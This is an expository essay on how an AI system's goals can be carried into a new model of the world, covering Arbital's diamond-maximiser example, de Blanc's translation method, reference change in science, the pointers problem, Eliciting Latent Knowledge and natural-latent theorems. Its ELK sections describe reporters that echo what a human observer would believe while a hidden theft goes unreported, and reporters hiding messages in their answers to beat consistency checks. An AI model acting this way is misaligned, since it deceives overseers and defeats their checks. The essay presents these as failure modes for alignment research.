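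The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, a problem called an *unknown substrate*. They can define a carbon atom by the six protons in its nucleus and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may turn out to consist of something else. Or the programmers may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model, a problem called an *unknown representation*.

AIXI, an idealised agent described by Marcus Hutter, has an extreme form of the representation problem. It considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory inputs. AIXI's programmers can read each program's output, such as a prediction of the next bits from a webcam. The best program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but the programmers don't know where in the program that model is or what format it has. If they reward AIXI for webcam images of diamonds rather than for actual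 diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

To isolate the problem of substrate, Arbital describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. It goes wrong as follows:

1. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and each has a list of its neighbours. The agent counts diamond by counting the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours.
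2. Experiments give results that depend on nuclei and quantum mechanics.
3. The agent cannot adopt nuclear physics, because none of its hypotheses describes a nuclear universe. The simplest one that fits the results is a classical universe with an enormous computer in it, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.
4. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside this computer. On its hypothesis, the diamonds that people dig up are only data in a simulation.

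Arbital points out that an agent that gives nuclear universes no probability behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there. Suppose an agent of the second kind assigns a probability of 0.999 to a nuclear universe and 0.001 to the giant computer. Turning a mountain into diamond scores zero, because the mountain contains no fundamental carbon. An action with one chance in a million of adding a gram of diamond outside the computer has an expected score of 0.001 × 0.000001, or a billionth of a gram, so the agent prefers it.

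A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and would count those instead. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a formula for it. Rebinding requires hypotheses general enough to include physics that nobody has foreseen, but structured enough for a program to search them for diamond. The program could search by description, for things with bonds to four similar things. Silicon crystals have the same arrangement of atoms, so the description would need more detail about carbon. Or the program could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, although glass imitations cause them too.

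The agent could also ask its programmers what to count as diamond. But if it was told that programmers consist of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it has the same difficulty finding the programmers.

The problem may arise in real systems long before they discover new physics. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing an alloy, and a capable system would presumably switch between levels of description in a similar way. The rule for counting diamonds could fail if the system adopted a more efficient way to represent them, even if its beliefs about diamonds stayed the same.

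A critic in the comments on the article calls the whole problem an artefact of the diamond example, because nobody should write "type 6" into an agent by hand. The critic argues that if an agent learns from its perceptions what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to, its beliefs about the referent should adjust when its beliefs about physics do. This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but the critic assumes that the agent has learned to attach the word to the right thing. The training records may fit several candidates, as they did for the thermometer and the gas. The critic also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

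### De Blanc's translation of goals

For very simple models, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked out a way to carry a goal into a new ontology. A utility function U gives each state of the old model a score. If a map φ turns each state of the new model into a state of the old one, the agent can score a new state *s* by translating it back:

U_new(s) = U(φ(s))

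The map may give probabilities instead of a single old state, in which case the agent averages the scores.

The models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a signal. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the signals. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so he looked for maps as close as possible to an exact one-to-one match. He added a second map, here called ψ, from the old model to the new one, and described choosing both maps to make this sum small:

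Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second approximates the first less well. The first term compares two predictions of what an action does. One comes directly from the new model, and the other comes from translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The second term makes the same comparison with the two models swapped, and the last two compare the predicted signals.

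In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a search program. The last column is for a different goal, standing in the third of the four old locations.

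| New location | Old location under φ | Score for "right end" | Score for "third location" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is unchanged. The added goal now gives partial credit for the middle of the corridor, which had no exact counterpart in the old model.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It does not cover continuous models, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also relies on structure alone, so it may transfer the agent's goal from a real object to a fake one. Suppose both models contain a real diamond and a perfect fake that produce the same signals and remain unchanged whatever the agent does. A map that matches the real diamond with the fake then gets the same score as one that matches it with the real diamond.

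### What "carbon" referred to

Rebinding a goal involves an identity claim. An agent that starts counting nuclei with six protons assumes that "nucleus with six protons" picks out the atoms that "carbon" referred to all along. Lewis's method of finding what fills a role suggests how the agent could justify this assumption. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he lets the role be described in any vocabulary that people understood before the new theory. For carbon, that could include soot, charcoal and the gas they give off when they burn. In the history of science, such searches have ended in several ways.

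In the simplest case, exactly one thing in the new theory fills the old role. If every possible carbon atom had six protons and six neutrons, the old and new counts of diamond would agree in every state the agent could bring about. Agreement only in the states observed so far would be weaker, because an agent that maximises a quantity looks for unusual states where that quantity is high, and the two counts could differ there. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, stated in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent rebinds "temperature" to the mean kinetic energy of atoms, it can control the temperature of a vessel of argon but not that of the radiation in an evacuated oven.

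Real carbon includes a harder case, carbon-14, whose atoms have the usual six protons but two more neutrons than the common kind. It forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. People who knew nothing of neutrons never decided whether such atoms should count as carbon. Chemists now count them because they classify elements by protons, but a person who wanted diamonds to last for ever might reasonably exclude them. Arbital compares this question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, since we might know all the facts about its brain and still not know how much we should care about it. On this view, rebinding a goal can require a judgement about what people value.

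Newton's word "mass" split in a way that classification cannot repair. Relativity has two quantities in its place. *Rest mass*, m₀, is the same for every observer, while *relativistic mass* grows with speed:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so nobody in Newton's time could have noticed the difference. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of them Newton's word referred to, because each makes a different part of his theory true.

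| Newtonian claim | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | True | False |
| Of two bodies moving alike, the one with more mass needs more force for the same acceleration | True | True |

Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" *partially denoted* both relativistic mass and rest mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. This keeps most of what Newton said true, but it would not determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent's goal is to increase the mass of a one-kilogram lump of iron. Accelerating the lump to 60 per cent of the speed of light raises its relativistic mass to 1.25 kilograms but leaves its rest mass unchanged, so the action achieves the goal only if "mass"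 means relativistic mass.

Thomas Kuhn thought that the reference of "mass" changed between Newtonian and relativistic mechanics, a case that *Meaning spaces* discusses as an instability of reference. If he was right, an agent that rebinds its goal from Newtonian mass to either rest mass or relativistic mass is adopting a new goal. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that natural kind terms can change their reference but argues that nobody has shown conclusively that a change of theory causes this.

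Some terms refer to nothing. Chemists once explained burning as the release of phlogiston. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes the usual argument against them, that the weights of the products show that a burning material absorbs oxygen rather than releasing phlogiston. Yet phlogiston theorists made successful predictions. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, explains this with a theorem. If a theory and a later one both succeed in some domain, then under natural conditions the old theory contains expressions that were responsible for its success and that correspond, in that domain, to expressions of the new one.

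"Releases phlogiston" corresponds roughly to "combines with oxygen" in ordinary burning, even if "phlogiston" alone corresponds to nothing. An agent told to make wood release its phlogiston could therefore rebind its goal to combining the wood with oxygen and light a fire, but an agent told to fill a tank with phlogiston would have nothing to rebind its goal to. The correspondence holds only where both theories succeed, and an agent may leave that domain while pursuing its goal.

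Even this example is disputed. Lewowicz (2009) argues that "phlogiston" did refer, to a matter of fire that Lavoisier kept and renamed caloric. Physicists have since given up caloric too, so an agent that rebinds its goal to caloric would only postpone the problem. The case for reference is stronger for Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", since the gas he made and breathed was oxygen. Philip Kitcher proposed that the phrase referred on some occasions and not on others, though a critic doubts that anyone can reliably tell which. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, also thinks that some of the theory's central terms can count as referring, but he puts more weight on how well the theory described the world's causal structure.

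De Blanc's procedure always returns the best map it can find, even if that map is bad, so it cannot report that a term refers to nothing.

### The pointers problem

People's own goals can have the same defect. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value is a function of latent variables in their models of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. People care about the actual values of these variables, so someone who wants a stranger to be happy is not satisfied by a smile that hides misery or by a false report.

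An AI could show people pictures from possible worlds, ask them to rank the worlds, and then bring about the ones they rank highly. Wentworth's example is a world with a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, people rank the world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, people rank the world low, and the AI may learn that they dislike such photographs.

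Even a perfect description of what people value doesn't help an AI if the description uses variables from the human model. The AI can either adopt the human model, along with its mistaken predictions, or keep its own better model, in which those variables may not exist. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do. His example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. In later work on natural latents, he looks for variables that different models can be expected to share.

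*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up from 2021, changes the example from people who want to make ghosts happy, a goal that arguably lapses if there are no ghosts, to people who believe that honesty and diligence matter because they please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, these people could keep their rules and drop the explanation, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or keep only the rules they would have adopted anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, and even if an AI predicted that reaction correctly, its prediction would not show what they would want after careful thought.

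The follow-up also discusses depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI might model those conditions and their links in detail without any variable for depression. Wentworth suggests translating between the AI's model and the human one as faithfully as possible. The follow-up replies that there may be no good translation, in which case an AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one.

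An alternative is to ask whether, by people's own standards, the AI's estimates follow the truth about depression. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even if she cannot follow the theory behind the judgement. The AI's estimates need not match the patient's, and rewarding a match would be dangerous because the AI could achieve one by misleading her. This test depends less on a shared ontology, but people still need some evidence that the AI's estimates deserve their trust.

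### The direct translator and the human simulator

One way to get such evidence is to ask the AI questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault in which an AI operates a security system to protect a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences may let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a convincing picture of it. The predictor must in some sense represent the theft to forecast that picture correctly, so people want a reporter, like the one in the gas example, to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

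The human model of the vault has three parts: a set S of possible histories, a probability P(s) for each history *s*, and a function O(s) that gives what the camera would show. The predictor has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and camera function O′. The two models may divide up the world quite differently, but both produce the same kind of observation ω, which here includes the video and the record of actions. Suppose a correct translation *c* turns each of the predictor's histories into a human one. A reporter can then answer a question in two ways:

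- Direct translator: start from the predictor's beliefs P′(s′ | ω), apply *c* to them, and read off the answer.
- Human simulator: take only the observation ω, work out what a person would believe, P(s | ω), and read off the answer.

The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator would find the points where the diamond is and check which of these places contains them.

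The two reporters can agree on all the training cases and still differ where it matters:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| Thief hangs a photograph with a visible edge | Badly faked diamond | No | No | Yes |
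| Thief installs a perfect fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The last case is not in the training set because people would label it wrongly. The person whose answers the human simulator predicts may know that tampering is possible. Suppose she starts with a 95 per cent probability that the diamond is safe and in view, and a 0.01 per cent probability of a theft hidden by a perfect fake. After seeing a diamond on the screen, she should believe it is safe with a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.0001), or about 99.99 per cent. The human simulator accurately reports that belief even when the predictor represents the theft.

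Neither reporter makes errors in training, so both get the same training score. As with the stuck thermometer, a single wrong label would favour the wrong reporter, which here is the human simulator. Putnam's argument concerned strange reinterpretations of words, but the human simulator needs only the ordinary meaning of "diamond" and the way a person ordinarily draws conclusions from a video.

### Why better labels may not be enough

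One possible remedy is to train the reporter on cases that would fool an observer. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault and label the result, since the tamperer knows about tricks that an observer would miss. This penalises a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter could still answer these cases correctly by imitating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick that people could think of, and it would then miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to people.

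AI assistants could teach people more physics, but producing explanations that people can follow may take far more computation than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the changes to the human model that would most improve its forecasts. In the worst case, the best model has no variables for diamonds or thieves, so people who adopted it would no longer know how to answer questions about them. They use the name "ontology identification" only for the special case where the predictor makes inferences in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. They could not say whether this case made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

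They also considered adding a *regularizer*, a penalty on some feature of the reporter other than its wrong answers. A human simulator has to contain a model of human beliefs, so a penalty for complexity would favor the translation *c* as long as *c* is simpler than that model. But the model has a fixed size, whereas *c* may grow as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person, until the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

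In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One family of proposals requires the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change little when the world changes little. In an example with ten thefts, a screen with a fake picture goes up in front of the camera each time. The first screen takes one second to go up, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports all ten thefts. The human simulator reports the first nine but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth, which is almost the same as the ninth. A penalty for large differences between answers to nearby cases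 would therefore count against the human simulator.

The penalty depends on a measure of how close cases are to each other, and the natural choice is the distance between the predictor's activations. But a predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the activations only slightly while greatly changing the situation described. The direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, while a human simulator might not. The organisation had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

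Another family of proposals rewards the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Truthful answers about a hidden theft help with this, while a human simulator's answers add nothing to what the video already shows. But the reporter can hide messages in its wording or, if designers allow only "yes" or "no", in its answers to questions that people cannot check. With 20 such questions whose answers can vary independently, it can send any of 2²⁰ messages, more than a million.

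Designers can require the answers to be consistent with one another, which makes it harder for the reporter to encode messages in them. But some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon, have no bearing on the rest. Designers can leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but a suspected theft also has many details that the video doesn't settle. The reporter may also use its answer about whether tampering occurred as part of the code. The organisation thought this counterexample required an extra pessimistic assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of counterexample could defeat.

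Each of these counterexamples shows that a method could fail with some possible predictor. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they wanted methods that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They do not estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, so a method that fails their test might still work on many real networks.

### Could an automatic method know when to stop?

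A response to the report discusses what would follow if someone solved the problem. It considers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and an *easy set* of cases that people can answer perfectly. An automatic method takes the labelled easy cases and a suitable predictor and produces a reporter. The reporter must be *conservative*, never outputting "yes" when the true answer is no, and *helpful*, outputting "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

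Under these two requirements, any new yes is correct, so researchers can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. Suppose the true answer is yes in 400 cases, and people can recognise 100 of them. If each round adds at least one more case, the reporters together recognise all 400 after at most 300 rounds. The argument assumes that researchers can always find another predictor that computes something useful. Its proponents did not prove that the process would ever cover every case if there are infinitely many.

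They find this result suspicious because extending a concept to strange cases seems to depend on what people value. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog could not digest ordinary food and would soon starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. An automatic method that extended "in the vault" to the mirrored diamond but did not extend "healthy" to the mirrored dog would seem to have information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which nobody put in the labels. The proponents concluded that no automatic method can be both safe and helpful when it starts from a limited set of examples, though they had no formal proof.

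Critics replied that the set of cases changes during the argument. At first it includes only cases where the question has a clear answer, which should exclude a diamond ground to dust, but later it includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. The assumption that researchers can always find a useful predictor is much stronger when doubtful cases are included, so a strange result is less surprising. Another reply was that a reporter could answer "ambiguous". A planner that carried out only plans that received a clear yes would keep the diamond safe without deciding whether diamond dust is a diamond.

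The proponents answered that a reporter needs to know people's values to recognise which cases are ambiguous. One critic thought weaker assumptions might be enough, since a reporter can safely accept anything that follows logically from its training examples and could stop expanding before it covers every case. The critic's position seems more plausible for the vault, where a thief who carries the diamond away behind a perfect fake has clearly stolen it, even if no person can see that on the video. It is less reassuring for the dog, because a person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see its working organs and call it healthy without noticing that the case was unusual.

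## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

The direct translator needs a correct translation from the predictor's variables to human ones, and Christiano and colleagues assumed that one exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a translation must exist. If two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, the theorem gives the condition under which one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, whichever variable the other uses.

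### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements made in two places or at two times. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains them with Λ_B. So far, the two latents need not have anything in common, which is Quine's indeterminacy restated for probabilistic models.

A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

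P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, the rolls of a die with an unknown bias give some evidence about one another, because a run of sixes suggests that more will follow. Once we know the bias, earlier rolls give no further evidence about later ones, so the bias mediates between them.

A latent is *redundant* if each observable on its own determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which we can work out from any one of several small patches.

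A *natural latent* both mediates between observables and is redundant across them. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes it as capturing all and only the information that the observables share, and illustrates it with a mixed sample of flowers. The sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres tall, while the tulips are red and under a metre. Species is a natural latent over height and colour because it can be inferred from either one, and among flowers of one species, height doesn't help predict colour.

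### The theorem and its converse

The theorem says that if R is redundant and Λ mediates, R is a function of Λ. For two observables with finitely many values, it can be proved as follows:

1. Fix any value λ that the mediator can take. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Both of these equal R. For any value r, the probability that R = r given λ is therefore the probability that f₁(X₁) = r times the probability that f₂(X₂) = r, so P(R = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)².
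3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so exactly one value of R has probability 1 given λ, and the others have probability 0.
4. Knowing λ therefore settles R.

If Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, it is redundant, meaning that it can be computed from either observable alone, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). Bob's latent Λ_B mediates between X₁ and X₂ by assumption, so Λ_A is a function of Λ_B. The agents must agree on predictions because Λ_A is a function of the observables, and Bob must also be certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal.

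Redundancy alone guarantees very little, because a constant is also redundant and any latent determines it. If Λ_A is also a mediator, every other redundant variable is a function of Λ_A. A natural latent therefore contains the least information any mediator can have and the most any redundant variable can have.

Conversely, no other kind of mediator gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates. Once we know X₁, learning X₂ can't reduce our uncertainty about X₁ any further. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so X₁ must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too, which makes it redundant.

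Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. The *conditional entropy* H(R | Λ) is the average uncertainty about R that remains after learning Λ. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, and it is zero if Λ determines R. The *conditional mutual information* I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that one observable gives about the other once Λ is known, so it is zero if Λ mediates perfectly.

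*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the approximate version in a few lines of algebra. The uncertainty about R given Λ has two parts, the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X₁)

The second part is at most H(R | X₁). What R reveals about X₁ is either something X₂ would also reveal or something X₂ leaves uncertain about R, so the first part is at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₂). Adding the two gives

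H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Small errors in the conditions therefore produce at most a small error in the translation.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the more common side, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

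The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The first batch determines its own median exactly, but the second determines it only approximately, because the two medians can differ when the bias is close to a half. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the second batch leaves the first batch's median substantially uncertain for about 6 per cent of possible biases. The uncertainty is roughly one bit in those cases and almost zero in the rest, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation, over all 1,001² pairs of head counts, gives 0.058 bits.

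The paper's version of the theorem uses twice the larger of the two redundancy errors, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The inequality above keeps the errors separate and gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because the proportion of heads in one is a good guide to the proportion in the other. The median captures less than one of these bits. The exact bias captures them all, but no finite number of flips can determine it, so neither is a good natural latent here. A compromise is to divide the possible biases into ten equal bands and use the band containing the coin's bias as the latent.

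| Latent | Information the batches still share | Uncertainty given batch 1 | Uncertainty given batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | Never fully determined | Never fully determined |
| Median of batch 1 | 2.9 bits | 0 | 0.058 bits |
| Bias in ten bands | about 1 bit | about 0.3 bits | about 0.3 bits |

Wider bands would be easier to determine from one batch but would leave more shared information unexplained. Narrower bands would work if each batch had more flips. Batches are also better observables than single flips because one flip gives very little information about the bias, and the error in the theorem's bound grows with the number of observables.

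### Distant parts of a gas

Temperature is a much better natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two small regions some distance apart. Either one is enough to calculate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to mediate as well, because the motion of the atoms is chaotic and soon destroys any other connection between the regions.

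At 300 kelvin and atmospheric pressure, a cubic millimetre of argon contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ atoms. The mean energy of N atoms typically differs from (3/2)kT by a fraction of √(2/(3N)), here about five parts in a billion, so one cubic millimetre determines the temperature to within about two millionths of a kelvin. If the temperature could initially lie anywhere in a 100-kelvin range, two such regions share about 23 bits of information. Rounding the temperature to the nearest hundred-thousandth of a kelvin leaves less than one bit of error in each condition, which is proportionally far better than the result for the coin.

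This assumes the density of the gas is known. Otherwise either region also reveals the density, and the natural latent is the temperature and density together.

The two observables can also be states of the same system at different times. In a sealed, insulated vessel of gas, an hour of collisions scrambles the atoms' positions and velocities but leaves their total energy unchanged. The energy is an approximate natural latent between the state of the gas now and its state an hour later. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever one part of a system's state persists while the rest is randomised.

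### What the guarantee amounts to

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, the theorem applies in each direction, so each latent determines the other. The latents match only up to relabelling. Alice's could be the temperature in kelvin, and Bob's could be the mean energy of an atom, the cube of the temperature, or an arbitrary code number for each temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but add that the agents must still work out which words stand for which latents.

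Two properties count as one variable if each determines the other under the agents' probability distribution. If a thermometer always works, its reading and the temperature of the gas are the same natural latent, but they are different properties by the modal criterion because the thermometer could have broken. The theorem covers only cases to which the agents give some probability, so its standard of sameness is closer to having the same extension than to being the same property. The theorem also doesn't help with Frege's puzzle, because a person can doubt that two latents are related even if each determines the other.

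Rare exceptions make little difference to the approximate version because entropy is an average. If the thermometer sticks at 300 kelvin in one record in a hundred, the state of the gas leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the reading. This is only slightly more than the 0.058 bits in the coin example, although the reading in the bad record may be wrong by 100 kelvin. In the vault, a one in ten thousand chance of a theft hidden by a perfect fake adds only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the diamond for someone watching the screen. An approximate guarantee could therefore hold for "the diamond is in the vault" and still fail in the case people worry about, a hidden theft.

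*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low conditional entropy may not mean that some function gives the right answer with high probability. For variables with finitely many values, low conditional entropy does guarantee this, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to at most half the conditional entropy in bits. The inequality doesn't limit how bad the wrong guesses are.

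The theorem also doesn't show that Bob has Alice's concept. Suppose Bob's latent is X₁ itself, a complete list of the atoms in one region. The temperature is a function of that list, but Bob may never have calculated the temperature or used it. The function may also be too complicated for anyone to find, and even with a proof that it exists, training could still favour a simpler human simulator.

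### Agreeing on predictions and parts

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about X₁ and X₂, but even this is a demanding condition for people and a system that predicts better than they do. Suppose X₁ is the state of the gas and X₂ is the thermometer reading. Alice is certain that thermometers never fail, so for her temperature is a natural latent over the two. Bob knows that thermometers sometimes stick. When the gas is at 400 kelvin and the thermometer shows 300, Alice's f₁ gives 400 and her f₂ gives 300, so her latent has no single value for Bob to translate. Field's example of Newtonian mass raises the same difficulty.

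Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory's variables explain everything that connects those parts, then a natural latent of the old theory must be a function of the new variables. Scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to a later theory. The result applies only to concepts that describe what the two parts have in common, and only where the old theory's predictions were right.

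The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe. Temperature is a natural latent between two regions of a gas, but not between the positions of all the atoms and their velocities. In an ideal gas of known density, the positions carry no information about the velocities, so the only natural latent between them is a constant. The visual guide adds that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted all the tulips blue, the definition of a tulip by height and colour would have to change.

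### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and fixing their common value makes the observables independent. Suppose two gauges each show "hot" or "cold" equally often and agree 90 per cent of the time. Since all four combinations of readings occur, only constant functions of the two readings always agree. A constant latent has an error of 0.53 bits, because it explains none of the information the gauges share. Using the first gauge's reading as the latent explains all of that information, but has an error of 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty about the first gauge that remains after reading the second.

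Psychologists often use a latent that mediates but isn't redundant. In *factor analysis*, they explain correlated test scores by an unobserved factor such as ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats this model as a minimal version of a network that learns representations. The factor scores remain indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and the axes are fixed.

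In the simplest case, a person has two test scores, each equal to her ability plus an independent error with the same spread as ability, so ability mediates between the scores. But together the scores account for only two-thirds of the variation in ability, and the rest can be assigned in many ways. Two sets of ability values can both fit the model yet have a correlation of only 1/3. Two networks with latents of this kind could therefore make identical predictions but rank people differently by ability.

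### Stochastic latents and condensation

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker kind of redundancy. It requires only that once we know one observable, we learn nothing more about the latent from the other, so neither has to determine the latent. An example in the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If both happen over the same range of temperatures, we can tell from either one whether the temperature is in that range, and the other adds nothing. We can't determine the exact temperature from either, so it is a *stochastic* natural latent. Whether the temperature is in that range is a *deterministic* natural latent, the kind in the theorem above.

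In August 2025 that post claimed to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors, but one step was invalid. A year later Lorell produced a new proof with the help of language models, which a computer program can check. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one, and contributors soon reduced this factor to 96. Even then, an error of 0.01 bits in the stochastic latent guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 0.96 bits, which could be nearly as much information as the observables share. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2. The flawed proof doesn't affect the translation theorem, which uses deterministic latents from the start.

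This work is useful in practice because stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find. Researchers can search a dataset for three variables where each mediates between the other two, then work out the constraint that links them.

A single natural latent has to be shared by every observable, which is too restrictive for much of the world. Thermometers in two cities all depend on the season, but those in one city also share its local weather. *Condensation*, by Abram Demski, introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows a separate latent for each group of observables. The theory scores a set of latents by how much information one must read to reconstruct any given group. If two agents' models both score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other, together with the latents for larger groups that contain the same observables. A perfect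 score requires every observable to determine all the latents that contribute to it, so this theory also needs redundancy.

### From the theorem to trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell report no experiment on a trained network. They argue from other evidence that concepts often converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already singled out the likely referents. Researchers find many interpretable features in networks and can sometimes merge parts of separately trained ones. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. None of this evidence measures mediation or redundancy. Critics also point out that current networks learn from photographs and text that people made, so they may converge because of shared data.

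Let X₁ be the records a forecasting network receives and X₂ the next record, and let *h* be the activations of a layer through which the whole forecast passes. If the forecast gives exactly the right probabilities, X₁ adds no information about X₂ beyond what *h* contains, so *h* mediates between X₁ and X₂. By the theorem, any variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine must then be a function of *h*.

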